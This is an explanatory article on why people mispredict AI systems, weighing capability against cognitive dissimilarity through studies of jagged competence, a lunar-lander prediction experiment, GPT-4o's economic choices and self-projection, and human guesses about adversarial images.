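# Why people mispredict AI behavior: cognitive dissimilarity or capability

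## The question and how it can be tested

People often guess wrongly what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do. They expect it to fail at a problem that it then solves, or they trust it with a task that it gets wrong. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study these errors by asking people for a prediction, running the system and comparing the prediction with the result. Misprediction is the gap between them, so it depends on the person as well as the system. A system that surprises a newcomer may not surprise an engineer who has worked with it for a year.

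Much of the recent work concerns large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. When people guess wrong about such a program, they check work that didn't need checking or pass on errors they didn't think to look for.

There are two main explanations for why people mispredict AI behavior. The first is capability, which is how much a system can do, measured as its success rate over a stated set of tasks. On this view, the system is too capable for people to follow. The second is cognitive dissimilarity, which is how far a system's successes, errors or way of working differ from those of humans. On this view, the system may be strong or weak, but experience with people is a poor guide to it. If capability is the cause, every more capable generation will be harder to predict. If dissimilarity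 is the cause, systems could become more predictable without becoming less capable, because developers could build them to fail where people expect failure, or users could learn their patterns.

### What each explanation predicts

An old argument for the capability explanation is that anyone who could foresee every move of a stronger mind could make those moves too, and would be just as strong. Another is that people learn how hard a task is by trying it or watching others try. A very strong system takes on work that most observers have never attempted and whose results they cannot check, so they have little to base a prediction on and get no feedback when it is wrong.

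The dissimilarity explanation starts from how people predict each other. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in current AI. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hiring. An employer tests applicants for the skills that set them apart and takes for granted the perception, reasoning and communication that nearly all adults share. An AI system has no such common base, so it may fail at the skills the employer didn't test. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that current models lack whole human abilities, such as monitoring one's own thinking, and that intuitions about how their behavior carries over from task to task are therefore "dramatically off the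 mark". The common error in these cases is human projection, which means predicting a system as if what is hard, similar or preferable for humans were so for the system too.

Changing one factor at a time can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a system becomes more capable while its competence profile, the pattern of tasks it passes and fails, stays human-like. It passes more and more tasks, in order from easiest to hardest for people. If capability is the cause, people's predictions should get worse as the system improves, especially once it surpasses the person predicting. If dissimilarity is the cause, predictions should not get worse, provided people know roughly how capable the system has become.

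Now suppose that capability, measured by the success rate, stays fixed but the profile changes, with some failures moving from hard tasks to easy ones. People's predictions should get worse if dissimilarity causes their errors, and should be no different if capability does. Both causes could be at work, in which case both changes would make predictions worse and the remaining question would be how large each effect is.

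A pocket calculator is a problem for the crude version of either view. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that it is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language, yet people know what to expect of it. They propose two separate factors: alignment, or how well a tool's pattern of success fits what the user expected beforehand, and clarity, or how certain the user is about what the tool can do. Long experience can give users clarity even if the tool is not humanlike. The dissimilarity explanation therefore needs an extra premise, that people have not yet learned the system's pattern or that the pattern is too irregular to learn.

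### The jagged frontier

The jagged frontier is an uneven boundary of AI ability, where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. Dell'Acqua and colleagues popularized the phrase with a 2023 field experiment on management consultants. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already noted in 1988 that machines could excel at high-level reasoning and still struggle with basic perception.

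The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which has three. In December 2024, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* reported that most language models counted two. The usual explanation is that a model receives text as tokens, numbered chunks that often span several letters, so it doesn't receive the letters individually. A user got the right answer by having the model list the letters before counting them, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before replying, answered correctly without that help. By January 2026, many models had improved on the question, but small variants still caused errors in recent ones, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026).

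A second case spread in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 or 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for the software company Opper, and 42 of them chose walking, which leaves the car at home. Only 71.5 percent of 10,000 human respondents chose driving. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the wording for seven models to find the cause. Masking the distance pushed every model toward driving, while changing the stated goal had small and inconsistent effects. The six models that failed switched to driving only at some distance between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. They roughly followed a rule that short trips are for walking, and an observer who knew the rule could have predicted their answers well.

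Newer models get the car wash puzzle right. On a later page from Opper, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 both chose to drive. Claude Fable 5 called the problem a "classic trick question", so the puzzle's fame may have helped. Models kept failing less famous puzzles of the same kind for longer. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests that use distracting numbers to hide an impossibility, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models in July 2026, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of them. Wu and colleagues kept the items that made a model fail, so the figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, and the models they tested are no longer the strongest.

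Reading an analog clock is the third case. The technology news site The Decoder reported in autumn 2025 that the best model correctly read 13.3 percent of the clocks in a test called ClockBench, compared with 89.1 percent for people. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports 50.6 percent for the top model some months later, and the same list of findings includes a Google model winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

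So the famous examples go out of date, sometimes within months. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Its results, published in November, cover 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The best of them hardly ever make mistakes on text puzzles and simple calculation, and misperceived images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

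The remaining errors also follow an unexpected pattern. People did worst on the mathematical and language prompts and best on the visual ones, and the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a complete reversal. Some of that reversal is probably an artifact of how Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts. They wrote prompts that looked easy and kept only those that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so the set cannot show how human and machine difficulty relate across tasks in general. It is harder to dismiss the finding that, within the final set, prompts that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than prompts that one tester missed (89 against 93 percent accuracy).

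Jaggedness in this sense is always relative to people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, make the point formally, and their measure keeps level and shape apart. For each task they take the model's result x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Extreme z-scores are clipped, for example at 3 and −3. The average z-score measures how strong the model is compared with people. The standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks is the jaggedness index. A model that beats people by a constant margin across tasks has an index of 0, and so does a far less capable model that trails them by a constant margin.

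The index uses scores on whole benchmarks, so it doesn't capture differences within them. Two models with the same score on a mathematics test may have failed quite different questions, and the pattern of failures within the test matters most for predicting single tasks.

### Kinds of prediction

In studies of misprediction, people make different kinds of predictions, and results for one kind do not always apply to another. A task-level prediction is a guess about whether a given system will pass a given task. A trend forecast is a guess about how strong AI systems will be at a later date, usually expressed as a benchmark score. Someone might have foreseen that accuracy at reading clocks would jump from 13 to about 50 percent without knowing which clocks a model would misread. In other studies, people predict a choice, such as whether to walk or drive, which chess move to make, or whether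 to take a safe bet or a gamble. The choice itself may have no right answer, and the share of predictions that would be correct by chance depends on the number of options, so 60 percent accuracy is poor with two options and remarkable with thirty.

The capability explanation seems most natural for predictions of choices, because a stronger system can pick an option that the observer never considered. It fits pass-or-fail predictions less well, because an observer can predict a system that passes nearly everything simply by always guessing that it will pass.

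Some prediction errors are unavoidable because language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. This variation is irreducible unpredictability, meaning that no observer could foresee it from the task and the system's record. Wunderlich ran the car wash question ten times on each of the 53 models, and the counts allow a rough split between irreducible unpredictability and misprediction proper, which better knowledge of the models would prevent. An observer who expected every model to choose driving would have been right in 106 of the 530 runs, while one who knew each model's usual answer would have been right in 492. The difference of 386 runs is misprediction proper. The other 38 runs, about 7 percent, are the irreducible part, in which a model departed from its usual answer.

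The share can be much larger. Kelly and colleagues scored models on whether they got a prompt and three close variants right on all 16 attempts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six recorded runs, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. If researchers run each task only once, they cannot distinguish consistent failures from occasional ones, and they will attribute some chance errors to observers.

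### Ten tasks and four systems

A small numerical example illustrates the two causes. Four systems attempt ten tasks, ranked by human difficulty from task 1, which almost everyone can do, to task 10, which almost nobody can. An observer knows only a system's total score and relies purely on human projection to predict which tasks it passes. If the score is 6, the observer predicts that the system passes the six easiest tasks and fails the other four.

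| System | Tasks passed | Score | Correct predictions | Chance agreement | Kappa | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 6 | 4 of 10 | 0.52 | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| C | all but task 2 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| D | all but task 10 | 9 | 10 of 10 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are equally capable, but the tasks B passes are scattered across the ranking, and the observer makes only four correct predictions for B, compared with ten for A. D is far more capable than A and has an equally human-like profile, and the observer still predicts every result correctly. In this toy world, only dissimilarity, not added capability, reduces the observer's accuracy.

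The observer predicted eight of System C's ten results correctly only because C has a high base rate, meaning an overall success rate, of 90 percent. Ignoring the ranking and predicting ten passes would have gotten nine right. The observer expected C to fail only task 10, but it failed only task 2. Since C failed exactly once, eight is the lowest possible score for a prediction with one failure.

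Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement between prediction and outcome with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For system B, the observer predicts a pass on 60 percent of the tasks, and B passes 60 percent. If the predictions fell on tasks at random, prediction and result would both be "pass" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both be "fail" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Observed agreement is 0.4, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.52) / 0.48 = −0.25. For C, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. Perfect prediction gives 1, as for A and D, and guessing gives 0 on average. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed et al., 2026) reports kappa beside plain accuracy for a related purpose, since accuracy can overstate a model's performance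 when some answers are correct much more often than others.

The other common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen task that the system passes as more likely to be passed than a randomly chosen task that it fails. Whatever share of tasks the system passes, an AUC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means no better than guessing.

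Kappa and AUC can disagree, and the disagreement helps show why an observer mispredicts. Suppose the observer of system D has outdated information and still believes its score is 6. He now predicts failures on tasks 7, 8 and 9, which D passes, and is right on only seven tasks. Kappa falls to about 0.29, but the AUC stays at 1 because he still has the tasks in the right order and is wrong only about how many D passes. This is one way rising capability does cause misprediction, since people's estimates can lag behind the system's level. Telling them the current score corrects this error, but it would not help the observer of system B, who already knew the score and still got six tasks wrong.

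The example also shows why people can reasonably prefer a weaker system. A user who gives system A the six tasks it should pass gets six good results, while a user who gives system C nine tasks gets eight good results and one failure, on a task so easy that nobody would think to check it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds an economic model of this problem, in which a system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if people cannot tell where it is reliable. Prunty and colleagues likewise judge a less capable system with systematic failures easier to use than a more accurate one whose failures follow no visible pattern. C's extra successes may well be worth the risk where errors do little harm.

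### What a decisive study would need

A study could settle the question by varying capability and cognitive dissimilarity independently. It would need at least four systems, like those in the table: a weaker and a stronger one with human-like profiles, and a weaker and a stronger one with profiles unlike a human's. Observers would predict how all four behave on the same tasks. Because the capability explanation concerns strength relative to the observer, the observers should also vary in skill, so that the same system is stronger than some of them and weaker than others.

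The experiment would also have to hold much else constant. Every observer should have equal experience with the system and know its score, or else ignorance of its level will look like an effect of capability. The systems should sound equally fluent and confident, and researchers should run each task several times so they can subtract random variation. The regularity of the errors also matters, because an error profile unlike a human's is much easier to learn when it follows a simple rule, as in the car wash case, than when it is scattered. Anthis and colleagues propose crossing this factor, how noticeable the error pattern is, with whether the errors fall on easy or hard tasks.

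Real models change in overall capability and in their profile of strengths and weaknesses at the same time, as a worked example by Morris and colleagues shows. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the average z-score on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of visual reasoning, rose from 0.49 to 1.38, while the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. If people had predicted the newer model better, either change could explain the improvement. Two benchmarks cannot establish a general trend, but every comparison between successive models has this problem. Comparisons within a generation have it too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 simple visual problems, on which people averaged 96.1 percent and the best model scored 10.6 percent. The sets of problems that different models solved barely overlapped, so there is no single "AI profile" that a study could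 hold constant while capability varies.

Researchers can instead script a system's answers and choose where it makes errors. This gives them full control, but the system they study is invented, and they usually study it on only one narrow kind of task.

A further obstacle is that a system's score limits how many mistakes an observer can make. An observer who knows the score can be wrong on at most twice as many tasks as the system fails, or twice as many as it passes, whichever is smaller. That allows eight errors in ten for system B but only two for system C. As a system approaches a perfect score, an alien profile can lower plain accuracy by less and less, so strong systems will look predictable even to observers who have no idea where they fail.

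The distinction between dissimilarity and capability becomes harder to draw on problems that no person can solve. Human difficulty is usually measured as the share of people who fail a task. That share is 100 percent for all of these problems, so it can't rank them, and there is no fact about what a human-like pattern of success on them would be. The capability explanation is also most plausible on these problems.

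## Predicting an AI that is no better than a person: a landing game and nine economic decisions

If people mispredict AI because it is too capable, a system that does no better than a person should be about as easy to predict as a person. Two experiments come close to testing this. In one, students guessed whether a neural network and a human pilot with the same success rate would each land a spacecraft. In the other, people predicted how a chatbot would gamble, wait and share money. Most of those choices have no correct answer, so the chatbot probably couldn't be too good at them for people to follow.

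### The landing game

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, used lunar lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a main engine and side engines to land a spacecraft between two flags before time runs out. They trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The network started with random moves, improved over many games, and developed an odd style. It tended to steer outside the flags and then slide along the ground until it was between them. Human players more often steadied the craft in the center and then lowered it.

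Trained networks usually play this game much better than people, so Kandul and colleagues equalized the success rates. The network and one trained human each succeeded in 60 percent of the recorded landings.

The participants, 119 students in Zurich, first played 30 rounds themselves. Then they watched recordings of 20 landings by each pilot. Each recording stopped at a random point between 50 and 75 percent of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. Kandul and colleagues paid eight Swiss francs for a correct guess on one randomly drawn landing per pilot and gave no feedback during the task. Only some of the students knew which pilot was flying.

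| Correct guesses (percent) | Network, successful landings | Human, successful landings | Network, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot named | 61.6 | 69.8 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Pilot hidden | 58.6 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The students predicted the human better than the network in all four comparisons, each time by a statistically significant margin. In a regression that pooled the two groups, the overall gap was nine percentage points. Telling students who the pilot was made no significant difference, which suggests that something in the flights themselves, rather than preconceptions about computers, made the network harder to predict.

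The students could barely predict the network. The percentages in the table work out to 58 or 59 percent correct for the network and 66 to 68 percent for the human. Always guessing "success" would have been right 60 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, is roughly 0.15 for the network in both groups, compared with 0.35 for the human when students knew which pilot was flying and 0.31 when they did not.

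Participants also didn't notice that they had done worse on the network. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many of the 20 guesses they had gotten right for each pilot, they gave nearly the same estimate for both, though they knew that they had done better than a coin toss. Kandul and colleagues were interested in human oversight of AI, where not noticing the gap may matter more than the gap itself, because a supervisor who believes that he predicts the machine as well as he predicts a colleague has no reason to ask for help with it.

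Students who landed more often in practice were also no better at predicting either pilot. They were more confident, though, estimating their own accuracy about two points higher for every ten extra percentage points of landing success. If the students failed because the pilots were far more capable than they were, as the capability explanation holds, the better players should have predicted better. This is weak evidence, though, because few of the students were skilled at the game. Most never landed once, and the average success rate was only 10.5 percent.

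Both pilots were better than the students by the same wide margin, yet the students predicted one pilot noticeably more accurately than the other. The gap in skill cannot explain that difference, and the pilots' different flying styles are the obvious candidate.

Dissimilarity isn't the only possible explanation, though. The study used one network and one human pilot, so a quirk of either could have produced the result. The students had also just flown 30 rounds themselves, presumably in something like the human style, and without feedback they could not learn how the network flew. The gap might shrink after an hour of practice with the answers shown. That would still fit the dissimilarity explanation, which assumes that people have not yet learned the system's pattern, but it would make the problem much less serious.

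A harder objection is that the recordings of the network may have contained less information. If a flight ends with a slide along the ground, its outcome may not be settled until late, and even a perfect observer would have to guess from a recording that stops halfway. Some of the nine points would then come from outcomes that no one could have predicted from the recording, and would be weak evidence about human intuition. Training a program to predict the outcomes from the same clips would show how much of the gap remains for an observer with no human habits, but Kandul and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

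### Scripted errors

Researchers can avoid both the single network and the information problem by writing the machine's answers themselves. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) did this in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, in experiments with 901 participants. People judged whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the other person again, and received advice from a supposed algorithm.

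To build the algorithms, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues first measured how often people got each case right. They then made some of the correct answers wrong. One version erred only on the cases that people found hardest, another only on the cases that people found easiest, and a third at random. They built each version at two levels of accuracy, one equal to a majority vote of people (60 to 76 percent across the three tasks) and the other at 84 percent. The design therefore varies dissimilarity and capability independently, as a decisive study would.

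Participants rated the algorithms with human-like errors as more predictable, but nobody tested this by asking them to predict an algorithm's next answer. They also rated these algorithms as more accurate, although all the algorithms were designed to be equally accurate. They could have been wrong about predictability too, and may just have liked the algorithms whose mistakes looked reasonable.

Feedback may be one reason these participants noticed a difference when the students in Zurich did not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each of the first 25 cases, which made absurd mistakes obvious. The students in the landing game never learned how any flight ended.

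### Nine economic decisions

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked about choices instead of successes. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them nine decisions involving small amounts of real money, counted in tokens worth a tenth of a cent each.

Two of the decisions were bets. Participants chose how much of 100 tokens to stake on a 35 percent chance of tripling the stake, and how much of 200 tokens to stake on an even chance of getting back two and a half times the stake. A third decision measured patience by having them state how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four versions of the dictator game, they decided how much to give to a stranger, who received the same amount, twice as much or half as much.

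The last two were games of strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot deciding on behalf of a busy user. They read the chatbot's exact instructions and earned ten cents for each prediction within 10 percent of the actual average. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but participants didn't know which model it was.

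| Decision | People's own choice | People's prediction | GPT-4o's choice | Relative prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake of 100, 35% chance to triple | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Stake of 200, even chance of 2.5 times | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Gift from 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Gift from 300 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
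| Gift from 100, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
| Gift from 100, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | 57.3 | 51.2 | 10.1 | 0.13 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The last column is the measure that He and colleagues chose before collecting the data. Let P be people's average prediction, Y the AI's average choice and X people's own average choice:

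relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

Accuracy equals 1 when the average prediction matches the AI, 0 when it matches what people themselves chose, and 0.5 when it is equally far from both. For the gift from 100 tokens, the average prediction of 31.7 tokens was 4.4 tokens away from people's own average of 27.3 and 17.2 tokens away from GPT-4o's average of 48.9. The accuracy is therefore 1 − 17.2 / 21.6, or about 0.20. People correctly expected GPT-4o to be more generous than they were, but they predicted only about a fifth of the actual difference.

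That was their best result. The figure ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, and the upper ends of the 95 percent confidence intervals stayed below 0.5. He and his colleagues call the pattern anthropomorphic projection, which is human projection applied to preferences.

The measure overstates people's accuracy in one row. In the first bet, they staked 32 tokens on average and predicted that GPT-4o would stake more, but it staked far less. The formula uses absolute distances, so a shift of 4.5 tokens in the wrong direction earns the same credit as one in the right direction. In the other eight decisions, people predicted the right direction.

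Low accuracy doesn't always mean that people thought of the AI as human, either. In the guessing game and the prisoner's dilemma, the average prediction was close to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, which someone with no idea might also enter. People's own choices also averaged near the middle, so we can't tell from these two decisions whether people were projecting their choices onto the AI or simply had no idea what it would do. The gifts are better evidence of projection, because both the choices and the predictions were well below the middle of the scale.

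### Self-projection

Averages hide large differences between people. In the study by He and colleagues, some people gave a stranger nothing and others gave half. These differences carried over into their predictions. Generous people expected a generous AI, and people who liked to gamble expected an AI that gambled, a pattern that He and colleagues call self-projection. It is a separate error from assuming that the AI behaves like people in general, or that it finds the same tasks hard.

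They measured it as the slope of each person's prediction against that person's own choice. Everyone was predicting the same number, GPT-4o's average choice, so a well-informed group would show a slope of 0. For the eight decisions with numerical answers, the slopes ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the choice was to cooperate or not, cooperators predicted a cooperation rate about 15 points higher than defectors did.

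Participants could have produced this pattern by remembering their earlier answers and repeating them. To check, He and colleagues also had people predict a tenth decision, a gift from 200 tokens, that they hadn't made themselves. People's gifts in the other versions still predicted how much they expected GPT-4o to give, while their choices in the two bets did little to predict it. That suggests people were projecting something like their generosity, not just repeating numbers.

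Both errors fit into one equation, which is a rearranged version of the model that He and colleagues use:

prediction = X + r × (Y − X) + ρ × (own choice − X)

Here r is the share of the AI's real difference from people that the predictor takes into account, and ρ is the strength of self-projection. A predictor with correct beliefs would have r = 1 and ρ = 0. In the decision about how much of 100 tokens to give away, r was 0.20 and ρ was 0.35. The correct prediction for GPT-4o was 49 tokens, but with these values someone who gives away 50 would predict about 40, and someone who gives away nothing would predict about 22.

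When users underestimate the difference, improving an AI can leave them worse off. Suppose that the loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the best one, and that a user who acts on habit loses 1 on average. Delegating to an AI that is always off by 2.1 would lose her 4.4. If she has r = 0.5, she expects the AI to be off by only 1.05, for a loss of 1.1. That is still worse than habit, so she doesn't use it. Now the developer improves the AI until it is off by 1.9. She expects a loss of 0.9 and starts to delegate whenever the effort of working out the decision herself would count as a larger loss than that, but each time she delegates she actually loses 3.6. The improvement hurts her because her earlier estimate of the loss, though too low, was high enough to stop her from delegating. He and colleagues prove that this can happen for any r between 0 and 1.

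### The same method applied to people

People project their own choices onto other people as well as onto AI. In 1977, Ross and colleagues described the false consensus effect, in which people take their own choices and opinions to be more common than they are. FORRT's *False Consensus Effect* explains that this happens because people use their own perspective as the reference point. So in September 2025, He and colleagues ran a second study in which 300 new participants made the same nine decisions and then predicted the average choice of other people.

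Self-projection was about as strong as before; on average, the slope for AI was 0.87 times the slope for people. But predictions about people were far more accurate. For the gift from 100 tokens, the group predicted 23.9 and the true average was 20.1, an error of less than 4 tokens, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. In the guessing game, the error was below 1 for people and 24 for GPT-4o. In all nine decisions, the error for GPT-4o was at least 2.7 times the error for people.

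The second group was older than the first, with an average age of 44 against 37, and gave away less. For this reason, He and colleagues decline to put much weight on the comparison. The published averages allow a rough check, which is to compare the second group's predictions with the first group's choices, even though the second group wasn't asked to predict them. In every decision, those predictions are still closer than the first group's predictions for GPT-4o were to GPT-4o's choices. The difference between the groups therefore seems unlikely to explain the result.

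This is probably the best evidence for dissimilarity in either experiment. People seem to predict both targets in much the same way, starting from what they would do themselves. When they predict a crowd of people, this works on average, because generous people guess too high, stingy people guess too low, and the errors largely cancel. When they predict GPT-4o, the high and low guesses balance just as well, but the average guess stays near the human average, which is wrong for GPT-4o because it is unlike the people guessing.

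It is evidence about only one kind of dissimilarity, though, a difference in preferences. Kevin He and colleagues did not vary how capable the AI was, so they cannot show that capability makes no difference. They also cannot say why people project. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Kevin He suggests that the marketing and design of AI products may contribute, along with the general habit of treating animals and objects as if they were human.

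### Experience with AI did not help

He and colleagues found that people who used generative AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than those who used it less, and paying subscribers were no more accurate than everyone else. The typical error was a little over 30 points on a 100-point scale, and it differed by only 0.1 points between heavy and lighter users, with a standard error of 1.3. The slopes for self-projection also hardly differed between groups.

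The finding is less surprising given that someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never sees how it would split money with a stranger, and so never learns whether a guess about that was right. The experiment shows that ordinary use doesn't teach people a model's preferences, but it doesn't show whether looking at the model's actual choices for ten minutes would.

In the same analysis, participants who agreed that AI makes decisions similar to those of humans had about 8 percent smaller errors than the others, and they did not project themselves significantly more. Under the simplest version of the projection explanation, they should have projected more and made larger errors. People's projection therefore doesn't seem to come from a considered belief that AI resembles them.

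### Which AI?

He and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in an unusual way. They told it to reply with only a number, and computed its average choice from the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of text in its answer. The model had no opportunity to reason before choosing, whereas current models often reason at length and chatbot users are used to seeing an explanation. A participant who imagined the chatbot thinking the problem through was mistaken.

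How "the AI" behaves also depends on which model it is. He and colleagues put the same questions to three other models of the time. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away an average of 49, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash none. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, so even an expert on all four could have been far off. Their average prediction was 32, very close to GPT-4o-mini's average.

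In each of the two pairs of models, people's predictions were closer to the smaller model's choice in eight of the nine decisions. This fits the capability explanation, because the smaller model was the weaker one. It also fits the dissimilarity explanation, because the smaller model's choices were closer to people's own in all nine decisions, for both pairs. The larger models were both more capable and less like people, so these two pairs can't show which difference made them harder to predict.

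It isn't clear that the larger models' choices were smarter, either. In the guessing game, the target was two-thirds of the participants' average, which came to 33.8. GPT-4o-mini guessed 33.8 on average and GPT-4o guessed 24.1, so the smaller model would have beaten the larger one.

In another experiment with the guessing game, people made the opposite mistake. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play in groups of three, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, language models that were already dated. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose zero, the equilibrium if everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to, rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the eleven who chose zero against the models, six said the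 models could reason their way to it, and four said the models would cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

Both models had chosen 50. Simple projection cannot explain this misprediction, since the same students expected different choices from machines than from people. They overrated how well two weak systems would reason, so the systems' capability cannot have caused the error. The result is somewhat fragile. All students played against people first, and the difference in average guesses is no longer significant without the one session that began with the three-player game against people. The mistake also did not make the students lose, because every number below 50 wins against two opponents who both choose 50.

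No published study appears to have repeated either main experiment with a newer model. The closest is probably *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), in which people rate how socially appropriate various splits of money are when a language model makes them instead of a person. These ratings don't measure what people expect, since someone can find a split inappropriate and still expect it. He et al. think that newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. They are more confident that self-projection will last, since people with different preferences cannot all be right about a single model's answer, whatever it is.

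Some evidence suggests that models' choices are still unlike people's. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which small changes in how options were presented swayed AI agents much more than they swayed people. An observer who ignores such details because they would hardly affect a person will mispredict these agents, regardless of how capable they are.

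More capable models may still be more regular in their choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a statistical program to predict some of a model's responses from others, such as its decisions from the probabilities it states. The program explains 60 to 90 percent of the variation in highly capable models' responses. Stronger models are less noisy than weaker ones and come closer to a simple rule of acting once their estimated probability passes a threshold. The program learned from examples of each model's behavior, which the participants in Zurich and on Prolific did not have. If these results carry over to other kinds of choices, more capable models are easier to predict for an observer who has studied them, and untrained people mispredict them because of what they assume.

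## Guessing how machines mislabel images

An adversarial image is one made or altered so that a neural network gives it a label no person would offer unprompted. Some look like meaningless patterns, such as slanted lines that a network labels "baseball". Others are ordinary photographs with small changes, such as a daisy that a network labels "jaguar". These errors look as unlike human errors as any that machines make, so the dissimilarity explanation seems to imply that people cannot foresee them.

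The networks in these studies give a probability to each label on a fixed list, often the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. To alter a photograph, an attacker calculates how a slight change in each pixel would shift the probabilities, then changes the pixels step by step until a wrong label has the highest probability. A limit on the change per pixel keeps the original object recognizable. The meaningless patterns usually come from an evolutionary program, which varies images at random and keeps those that the network labels with the highest probability.

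### Thinking like a machine

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants and five sets of images, none of them designed with human vision in mind. In the first experiment, participants saw 48 patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and chose between AlexNet's label for each pattern and a wrong label taken at random from those of the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, and 98 percent of participants did better than chance.

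Randomly chosen alternative labels make the task easy. Someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that color. A second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". Two other experiments offered all 48 labels at once.

Another experiment used images that look like colored television static, which an earlier paper had called "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Participants saw eight of these images alongside photographs of, for example, robins, and picked the image that the machine had labeled "robin". They matched each of the eight images to its label more often than chance.

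The table combines these results with the average agreement in each experiment, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). The last column corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does.

| Images and options | People above chance (%) | Average agreement (%) | Chance (%) | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
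| Patterns, random foil | 98 | 74.2 | 50 | 0.48 |
| Patterns, machine's second choice as foil | 91 | 61.6 | 50 | 0.23 |
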